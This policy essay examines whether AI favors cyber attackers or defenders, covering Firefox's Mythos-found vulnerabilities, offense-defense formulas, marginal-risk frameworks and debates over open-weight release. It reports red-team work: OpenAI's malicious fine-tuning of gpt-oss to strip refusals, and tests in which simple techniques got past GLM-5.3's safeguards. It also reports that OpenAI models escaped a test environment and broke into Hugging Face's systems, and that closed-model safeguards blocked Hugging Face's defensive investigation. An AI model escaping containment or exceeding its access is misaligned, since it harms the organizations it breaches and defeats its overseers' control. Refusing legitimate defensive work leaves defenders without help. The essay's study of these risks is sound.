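# What AI policy arguments mean by the cyber offense-defense balance

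## What "offense-defense balance" can mean in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack computer systems compared with defending them, for a stated goal, set of actors and level of spending. Political scientists developed the idea to study war between states. It now features in AI policy arguments because models that find and exploit software flaws help both attackers and defenders, and someone has to decide who may use them. Some people defend releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Others want defenders to get capable models first, or want the law to impose security duties on operators of critical infrastructure. All of them appeal to the balance, but they often measure different things.

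In April 2026 Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix.) Elite researchers could find flaws that automated tools missed, but only slowly. This favored attackers, who can spend months on a single flaw. The team argues that a model that finds such flaws with little effort removes that advantage. It also thinks the number of flaws is finite.

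Several people from the security industry responded in SC Media's *Firefox report offers early insight into Claude Mythos AI model*, and none disputed the count. John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs thought the browser was the wrong thing to look at, because Mozilla already had a mature process for finding and fixing flaws. Most makers of industrial controllers and internet-connected devices lack such a process, and none of these makers had access to the model at the time. He expected attackers to target their products once the public could use the model.

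Gallagher and Mozilla can both be right, since Gallagher is talking about factory equipment and Mozilla about a browser. Matan Shavit of the security company Hadrian disagrees with Mozilla more deeply. He called the model a net positive for defenders in the short term and neutral to negative over time, because attackers usually catch up. Mozilla expects a frightening start but a good outcome. Anthropic does too, reasoning from the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers early on, and they now help secure key open-source software. Agreeing on definitions would not settle this dispute, because Shavit and the two companies disagree about what the model will lead to. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model can also carry out multi-stage network attacks on its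 own.

### An idea from the study of war

Robert Jervis made the balance a central concept of international relations in 1978. He was concerned with the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations for its own safety alarm its neighbors. He argued that the easier attack is relative to defense, the more threatened states should feel and the more inclined they should be to strike preventively. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, identify two elements in Jervis's account: how effective an investment in attack is against an investment in defense, and how much a state gains by moving first.

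In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed treating the gain from moving first as a separate subject from the offense-defense balance. They defined the balance as what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent on the forces it deployed. Sean Lynn-Jones had given a similar definition in 1995, in which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to beat a rival that has invested $1 million in its defense.

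Such definitions were workable for territory because anyone can see who holds it, but cyberspace has no equivalent. An intruder may want to copy files, lock a hospital's records for ransom or wreck a centrifuge, and each takes different resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. On land, the usual presumption favors defense, with a rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defender's force. In cyberspace, many people believe that offense has the advantage, though the policy researcher Andrew Lohn (2025) reports no consensus in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

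### The balance as a function

Garfinkel and Dafoe begin with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of the attacker's success. E[S] is the expected value of S, its average over many repetitions. The formula doesn't define success or the units of investment, so anyone who uses it has to specify both.

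Their cyber example counts zero-days. Suppose a program contains N flaws, both sides search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. As long as neither side has found everything,

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

If there are 10 flaws, a defender who invests 5 units finds five of them. An attacker who invests 4 units finds four, and on average the defender has missed two of these, so the attacker's expected success is two zero-days.

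The function yields two measures of the balance. The ratio-for-success holds the result fixed and compares the investments: it is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen level of expected success. In the example, an attacker who wants 2 zero-days against a defender spending 5 must spend 4, so the ratio is 5/4, or 1.25. A higher number means an easier attack. (Lynn-Jones put the attacker on top of the fraction, so his 3:1 comes out here as one third.)

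The success-from-a-ratio is the result produced by a fixed ratio of investments. If attacker and defender both spend 5 units, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of them, so the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days. An insurer that takes both budgets as given and wants to know the losses needs this measure, while a ministry deciding how much protection it needs against a known kind of intrusion should use the ratio-for-success.

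Both measures drop assumptions implicit in the older definitions. Under Lynn-Jones's definition, if an attacker's $3 million is just enough to beat a defender's $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and victory is either certain or impossible. The newer measures allow for chance and partial success. They also depend on the size of D, so the balance can shift simply because both sides spend more, which matters to the case for giving defenders a head start.

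Whether AI changes the function F depends on how investment is measured. If investment is measured in dollars, a model that halves the cost of finding flaws changes F. If it is measured as capability at finding flaws, which is how Garfinkel and Dafoe treat automated tools, F stays the same and both sides have larger values of A and D. Two analysts with identical data could therefore disagree about whether the model had changed F.

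The zero-day example also optimistically treats a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it, as though every user received the patch at once. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. A browser maker can do that. For other software, Lohn notes, installing a patch has often taken much longer than writing it, because updates can require downtime and a faulty one can cause an outage.

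### Costs, benefits and particular operations

In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University compares the net value of offense (its benefit minus its cost) with the net value of defense. She thinks looking at costs alone is a mistake. The costs depend on how complex each side's goal is and how well its organization manages complexity. The benefits depend on the situation and on who is judging. This balance exists only for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries, and she advises people to stop claiming that cyberspace as a whole favors offense.

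Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Breaking into computers is fairly cheap, but making centrifuges fail covertly required knowledge of pressure settings and working methods that engineers seldom store on a computer, and getting it took expensive intelligence work. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by fewer than three months. Measured by cost, the defense had the advantage. But both sides valued Iran's nuclear weapons program at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might well spend that much again.

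Her comparison is hard to quantify. Lohn points to cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million, and perceived benefits are even harder to quantify. Her insistence on naming the operation still applies to AI. For example, the essay *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that finding flaws should favor defense in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches roll out slowly. It argues that exploiting flaws favors offense, with one exception for a defensive use of exploit development.

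Protecting a live network is different from repairing source code. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. Attackers can tell whether an exploit worked, and automated tools handle that kind of clear signal well. Defenders often cannot tell whether an action has helped, and a mistake, such as a firewall rule that breaks a business function, causes the kind of disruption they were trying to prevent. Mozilla's engineers, who were repairing source code, could test a change before it reached users.

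Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since an intelligence warning in June, while observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is some evidence against a sudden shift toward offense, though it covers only three months.

### From one machine to the whole internet

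Jason Healey's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) sorts the disagreements by scale. It describes five frameworks and places the log4j flaw in each. The flaw, in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021 and affected hundreds of millions of devices.

| Framework | Who or what it compares | The log4j example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | One system against a threat | Patching the flaw on a single system |
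| Dyadic | One attacker against one defender | Russian military intelligence exploiting the flaw in a particular operation |
| Operational | Adversaries contending inside networks | U.S. Cyber Command trying to stop that operation |
| Strategic | One state's campaigns against another state | The same operation as sabotage of Ukraine, alongside or in place of an invasion |
| Systemwide | All attackers and all defenders | The global push to patch tens of millions of systems |

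A defender can do well at one scale and badly at another. A rich company may patch every copy of log4j it owns and still depend on hundreds of suppliers that have not patched theirs.

Healey holds that attackers have had the systemwide advantage for decades. Slayton's Belfer Center brief rejects this sort of general claim. They disagree about whether it makes sense to ask about a balance for the whole internet, not just about terminology. Healey thinks scholars have relied too heavily on Stuxnet, which was so elaborate and carefully targeted that it may tell us little about cheap attacks on thousands of victims. Incident counts partly support him. One of the most complete international-relations datasets lists 267 incidents for a decade, while a leading computer-security database lists nearly 30,000 confirmed incidents for a single year. Even one event can be hard to count. Russia's intrusion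 through SolarWinds, a maker of network software, can be counted as one campaign, 110 active break-ins, or 18,000 latent ones.

A systemwide balance is still hard to measure. One measure Healey suggests is how long intruders go unnoticed. In 2016, victims took months or more to detect nearly 70 percent of breaches and detected only about a quarter within days. By 2020, the proportions had reversed. Healey suspects that ransomware explains much of the change, since extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, so defenders may have improved less than the figures imply.

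### Lohn's review of the arguments about AI

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments from the literature for a defensive advantage in cyberspace and nine for an offensive one. He then asked how AI would strengthen or weaken each argument, at levels of AI ability ranging from that of early 2025 to well beyond human experts. He examined whether AI would shift the existing balance and did not try to decide which side was already ahead.

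Some of the arguments have direct counterarguments. Attackers need to succeed only once, but they usually have to get past several layers of defense to do so. AI lets them try more often, but each extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them and trace the attack to its source.

Defenders seem to have a fairly clear advantage in a few situations. For example, a defender can run a large model on its own hardware to scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder in the same network would risk detection by scanning that software there or sending it elsewhere. This advantage is limited to software the defender controls, since anyone can study open-source software at home unobserved.

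In other cases, the answer depends on facts that nobody had. Expert-level AI could let a small organization configure its systems as well as a large company does. Whether that would keep out attackers with the same AI depends on how many undiscovered flaws and techniques remain. If few remain, defenders could find most of them and leave even superhuman attackers with little to use. If many remain, good attackers will often get in anyway. Mozilla is betting that there are few enough to find, at least in a browser. It also judges Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, so AI seems to have reached Lohn's expert level at this one task, finding flaws, within about a year of his review.

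Lohn also shows that the same fact, that defense is expensive, can support either side. People have taken the high spending as a sign that offense has the advantage, but if the balance is measured by damage, that spending may favor defense by making serious harm difficult. He adds that the balance can refer to coercion, where a small country gains influence by threatening a larger country's many digital targets, even if it attacks less. It can also refer to inconvenience, in which case having to remember thirty passwords is a sign that the balance favors offense.

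He concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense. He lists forty-four effects, some of which could go either way, and calls his assessments preliminary. Because he does not weight the effects, he does not show that they cancel out, and a narrower question may well have an answer. In a related report, CSET says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI can reliably do the hardening work that now overwhelms them and if they keep up with faster discovery of flaws, but it calls that advantage "far from guaranteed."

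### Four choices in every policy argument

Anyone who says that AI, or one particular model, favors attackers has made four choices, often without mentioning them.

Claims about the offense-defense balance can differ in their baseline, the situation with which the speaker compares. Suppose attackers would break into 100 organizations a year without modern AI, 140 with the models already available, and 145 after one more open-weight release. The release adds 5 break-ins a year compared with today's models, but the total is 45 higher than it would be without modern AI. Someone deciding whether to allow the release needs the first figure, while someone deciding how much to spend on defense needs the second. Baselines also become outdated. Lohn's "current state" is the state of cyber conflict in early 2025, before Mythos Preview.

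People who make the same forecast can reach opposite conclusions if they consider different time horizons. If attackers gain first but defenders gain more once both sides have fully adopted the technology, someone worried about the next two years has a reason to slow the spread of capable models, while someone focused on the period after full adoption has a reason to speed it up. The advantage can also shift over the life of a single software flaw. According to research that Healey quotes, attackers have a solid advantage until a patch appears, defenders gain ground as they install it, and attackers regain the lead in the long run as patching efforts wane.

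The balance also depends on whose security counts. In April 2026, about 40 organizations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Gallagher complained that makers of industrial equipment were not among them. An analyst who weights defenders by their number of users will put heavy weight on Firefox. One who counts organizations will mostly count small ones without security staff, and one who weights by consequences will look first at water and power. It also matters who the attacker is. As Lohn observes, a widely available model that could find new flaws would give ordinary criminals a capability that only the most advanced states have had, so the same model could help a novice greatly and an intelligence service much less.

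The last choice is between typical and extreme losses. Tail risk is the chance and size of rare, extreme losses, such as those that can follow when many systems share one piece of flawed software. Such losses are a central worry in the case for regulating critical infrastructure. Suppose a technology cuts ordinary losses from cyberattacks from $10 billion to $8 billion a year, but raises the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The world is better off in 99 years out of 100, but the expected yearly loss rises from $10.5 billion to $13 billion. This calculation is harder for real disasters. Healey cites economic modeling he oversaw in 2015, in which attackers gain outright supremacy on the internet and the world forgoes up to $90 trillion of output over 15 years. He gives no probability for that outcome, and nobody can calculate an expected loss without one.

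## The case for releasing open-weight models

Supporters of open-weight release argue that a new open model adds little to what attackers can already do, and that defenders gain more than attackers when both can use the same model. Most supporters make both arguments and also cite benefits unrelated to security, such as competition, lower prices and independence from a single supplier.

The most prominent statement of their position is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers dated July 24. It came out four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). By early August the letter had 235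 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed later, and Google and Mozilla also signed. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described it as the industry's clearest public skeptic of open-weight models at the frontier.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders can breach or misuse closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want rules that respond to demonstrated harms. They don't estimate how much harm a release would cause or prevent.

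### What one more model adds

The quantity they would have to estimate is the release's marginal uplift:

U = E[H | release] − E[H | no release]

H is the harm from cyberattacks over some period, and E[H] is its expected value. Everything else, including rival models, older hacking tools, human experts and existing defenses, is available in both terms. Suppose cyberattacks would cost a country's organizations $500 million next year without the release and $510 million with it. The uplift, U, is $10 million, even if criminals use the new model in attacks costing $100 million, because they would have carried out most of those attacks anyway with other tools. U is negative if the release prevents more harm than it causes.

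Models that are about to appear also matter. If a rival will release an equally capable open model in six months, today's release brings the harm forward by six months and adds nothing after that. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a version of this argument: open models follow closed ones so quickly that limits on access help only briefly, and governments would do better to spend their money and attention on resilience. (The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.) But the same reasoning shrinks the benefits of a release, because defenders in this example also gain only six months of earlier use.

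### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in the most detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the risk that open models add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They assessed it in six steps, adapted from how security engineers analyze threats. They applied these steps to several cases, including automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for flaws in other software.

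1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how it would work, and who would attempt it with what resources. Here the attackers were individual hackers, small groups and states.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers had used fuzzers for years, along with Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can withstand a break-in. Well-resourced attackers already automated part of their search.
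3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders could run the same tools first. They could also build several layers of protection, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Advertisements on the dark web promised such tools, but it was unclear whether those tools ran on open models. A closed model's developer can monitor its users, but may struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
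5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Researchers were already using language models to extend the reach of fuzzers, and Google was using them to explain what malware does. Kapoor and colleagues expected analysis at machine speed to favor defenders, who have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved.

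They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same procedure to sexual images made of people without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and few good defenses, because open models let non-experts produce such images of a specific person. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out steps of the procedure. They said an incomplete study could still be right, but did not on its own show that open models had increased the risk.

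The low verdict on vulnerability detection applied to the models of February 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February. Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the new model can build complete exploits without human help. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries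 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

These results are about capability, but the fourth step also depends on what malicious people have actually done, and there is less evidence on that. A security consultant told Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions, which shows interest but not success. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is closer to the evidence that was missing in 2024, but an open-source agent is software built around a model, and that model may be closed.

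The assumptions in the sixth step are less well supported than they used to be. Some defenders still have better tools than attackers, but much of that lead comes from restricted releases such as Project Glasswing, which weakens an argument for openness. Whether the balance will change dramatically is now the main point of disagreement.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned against lumping different cyber threats together, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows why. It reports that the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for real flaws, up from 24.4. Someone who looked only at finding flaws would conclude that GLM-5.3 added a little to what people could already download, and would miss the much larger gain in exploitation.

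The framework can still be used with new evidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it can't settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of release against the added risk. It also covers only threats someone has already thought of.

### OpenAI's release test

OpenAI applied this idea in a test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests or to become better at something dangerous. Developers had usually checked whether an open model, as released, refused such requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by retraining it, a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI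 then compared the result with models that people could already use.

The researchers considered an adversary group with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to retrain gpt-oss but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. For cybersecurity, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver has to get past a practice system's security to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, which also included five simulated networks where the model had to carry out a whole operation step by step.

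The extra training raised scores on the professional puzzles slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3, OpenAI's closed model. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing gpt-oss's refusals didn't improve its results because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a professional to solve all the networks and most of the puzzles.

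Retraining made more difference in biology than in cybersecurity, and the modified model scored slightly higher than existing open models on some biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add little risk in either field, and OpenAI considered their results when deciding to release it.

This is clearly a better way to find a model's worst case than counting refusals. It could still have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss was, because the training set contained no real-world zero-days and the tools around the model were simple. On the other hand, the researchers didn't retrain the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

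I would put more weight on two other limits.

The only cybersecurity comparison was with o3, a service that OpenAI could monitor and cut off, so an open model could be weaker than o3 and still be more useful to a criminal. Also, if each release is tested only against what is already available, a series of slightly more capable models can all pass while total risk becomes very high. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

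### Why defenders might gain more

The second argument starts from defenders' poor record before AI. Joshua Saxe (2026) writes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that a skilled team with enough resources can already get into any organization it wants. His evidence is the penetration test, in which a company pays people to attack it. He recalls in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that testers reached their objectives alarmingly often over his long career in the industry. Better tools can't add much to attackers' success when it is already so high. Defenders have far more to gain because they have years of unfixed weaknesses and too few people to fix them.

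Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before anyone else sees it. He hopes that a company might eventually have a hundred AI agents finding and fixing problems for every human security engineer. He also points to earlier scares over tools that both sides could use, including Metasploit and fuzzers, and says that the people who expected defenders to benefit were right each time.

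Saxe's main evidence about AI is that there had been no flood of breaches by the middle of 2026. He argues that AI should already have caused one if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back. This is reasonable evidence that attackers had gained little so far, but it doesn't show that defenders had gained much, and it predates GLM-5.3. The argument is also a problem for his own side, because if attackers rarely need new flaws to get in, finding and fixing more of them won't keep many attackers out. The benefit would have to come from more routine work that he also recommends, such as closing exposed administrator pages, requiring a second login factor and replacing outdated software. He thinks AI can do much of this, but only after an enormous amount of engineering around the models.

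Saxe's argument about defenders supports wide access to closed models more directly than it supports open weights. He wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, because attackers are unlikely to rely on a service that watches and blocks them. His main reason for supporting American open-weight models is his fear that much of the democratic world will end up running Chinese models on its servers. He accepts that stronger American open models could help attackers work unobserved, but considers this the smaller risk. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes how hackers could use private models as capable as GLM-5.2 to manage teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in.

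Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, has an argument that does depend on openness. In Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), its staff point out that an organization can run an open model on its own machines, inspect how it works and train it on confidential data without sending that data to a supplier. They also think that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model alone, so a defender with a smaller model and deep security knowledge might match Mythos at lower cost. (A skilled attacker might too.)

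In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, the safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. This is the best concrete example for the second argument, because an open model did defensive work that the safeguards on closed models had blocked. But it is a single case, and the closed models' developers could have solved the same problem by letting verified defenders past the safeguards.

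Z.ai gave similar reasons for releasing GLM-5.3. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, not just a few holders of closed models. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside the model. In its announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks." It gave selected security partners access two weeks before the planned public release, but admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights afterward.

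### When both arguments can hold

The two arguments measure different things, which is easier to see if the uplift has two parts:

U = a − d

Here a is the expected harm from whatever the release adds to attackers' abilities, and d is the expected harm that defenders prevent by using the released model. In the first argument, a is close to zero, so the release changes little. In the second, d is larger than a, so the release substantially reduces expected harm.

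The argument that releasing a model adds little for attackers can easily undercut the argument that it helps defenders. If equally good models are already free to download, the release adds little for defenders too. A release that is a large enough advance to transform defense has probably given attackers a large advance as well. Both arguments can hold only when attackers and defenders start from different positions.

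| Do attackers already have an equivalent? | Do defenders? | Likely effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Little change for either side |
| Yes | No | Defenders gain most, and both arguments hold |
| No | Yes | Attackers gain most |
| No | No | Both gain, and the result depends on who uses the model sooner and better |

Supporters have some reason to think that attackers have equivalent models and many defenders don't. Criminals can ignore licenses and terms of service. A legitimate security team faces refusals, prices and rules about sharing confidential data, and a foreign team can suddenly lose access. On June 12, 2026, the White House placed Mythos and Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both products entirely, according to the Stimson Center.

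But if Saxe is right that attackers avoid closed models, an open model of the same ability gives them something new. Tests by Fasano and colleagues support the same conclusion. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Before GLM-5.3, a criminal who couldn't get past a closed model's safeguards may have had nothing as good, though an intelligence service with its own experts and tools probably had something comparable.

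Defenders differ just as much in what they gain from open weights. Glasswing's partners already had Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 gave them little, while a volunteer who maintains an open-source library may have had nothing comparable. Small organizations may also struggle to run GLM-5.3, because its 753 billion parameters are far too many for an ordinary office computer. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, describes the cost of running such large models as a barrier to attackers, but it is also a barrier to small defenders. A hospital without security staff will benefit mainly when someone else uses the model, such as a contractor who checks its network or a maintainer who fixes the software it depends on. The hospital would still have to install the maintainer's fix.

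## The case for restricting open releases above a danger threshold

Supporters of a danger threshold can accept that the next open-weight model may add little to what attackers already have, but they argue that this does not make its release acceptable. They judge releases by total risk, meaning the expected harm from all AI-enabled attacks, whichever model contributed to it. Nobody can observe total risk before a release, so they choose a capability level as a proxy and oppose open release of models above it.

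Suppose AI-enabled attacks cost a country $20 billion a year, and its government thinks it can tolerate at most $15 billion. A new open model that adds $10 million easily passes the marginal test. But the country is already over its limit under the total test, perhaps because of many earlier releases that each passed the marginal test.

The total test is a poor guide for one developer deciding about one model, though. Blocking this release would still leave yearly losses at $20 billion, and if the model helped defenders more than attackers, blocking it would make things worse. The test works better for setting a rule that binds every developer, because the rule can be chosen with the aim of keeping yearly losses under $15 billion. The position is therefore most convincing as a proposal for law or common standards, and weakest where the rule can't reach some developers.

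*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to set such a threshold for open models. Tse and colleagues write for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3 and a publisher of open models. They consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. Because this comparison is a judgment with no units, two honest assessors could disagree. A model can also be too dangerous this year and acceptable later, once defenses have improved. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society," but published weights reach every society at once, including those slowest to install patches.

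They also conclude that an open model should face a lower capability limit than a closed one. A closed model's developer can turn some users away, while an open release reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded teams. Casual users don't need to know how to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result.

### What a developer cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that OpenAI could not have done that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and no developer can reliably stop people from using or sharing the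 copies they have.

Safeguards don't reliably prevent misuse of an open model, because users can remove them. Filters that check requests and answers sit outside the model, so anyone running it can switch them off. Retraining can strip out a model's refusals, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open text models that people had retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

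Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more lasting safeguard, because later users can't reactivate something the model never learned. This has worked well for some biological knowledge. Whether it can work for hacking is unclear, since a model that understands software well enough to defend it has learned much of what an attacker needs.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people retrain it, connect it to better tools and learn how to use it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren reports that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models that are weaker than the best closed ones. A test on release day therefore shows only the minimum that the weights will eventually make possible. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss narrowed the gap between test results and eventual capability,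 but it could not include techniques that nobody had invented yet.

The irreversibility argument has a limit specific to cybersecurity, because defenders can fix the flaws that a released model helps people find, even though its weights are permanent. Once they have fixed everything that a two-year-old model can find, that model is much less useful to attackers. The argument is therefore weaker for a browser than for an industrial controller that nobody patches.

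In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make a general case for deciding before there is clear evidence of harm, warning that waiting for it could be damaging. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that someone can manage its risks. The absence of catastrophic misuse so far is some evidence about the safety of models people have already had, though little about that of a much more capable one, so their claim that it is no evidence of safety goes too far.

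### A worked example of waiting

Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its new model is benign, in which case open release would bring society a net $200 million. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case release would cause a net loss of $1 billion. The expected value of releasing it now, in millions of dollars, is

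0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80

Release looks worthwhile. But suppose six more months of testing would show for certain which kind of model it is. If it is benign, the delay costs $40 million in lost benefits. If it is dangerous, the developer never releases it. The expected value of waiting is

0.9 × (200 − 40) + 0.1 × 0 = 144

Releasing now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better by $64 million because the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after only $50 million of damage, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 50 = $175 million, which is more than waiting would be worth.

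The result also depends on what the developer learns during the delay. If the tests catch only a share q of dangerous models and never flag a benign one, waiting is worth 44 + 100q, which beats immediate release only if q is above 0.36. A developer that waits six months but runs uninformative tests has delayed release for no benefit.

Supporters of open release would probably dispute the $40 million figure for the cost of a six-month delay. If defenders urgently need the model, the cost could be far higher. With perfect tests, waiting stops being worthwhile once the delay costs more than about $111 million. Much of the disagreement is about how much the delay would cost, and nobody has a good estimate.

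The example leaves out other developers as well. It assumes that if this one waits, no equivalent model appears in the meantime.

### How companies write their thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared company thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They used the policy versions available in January 2026, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

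OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

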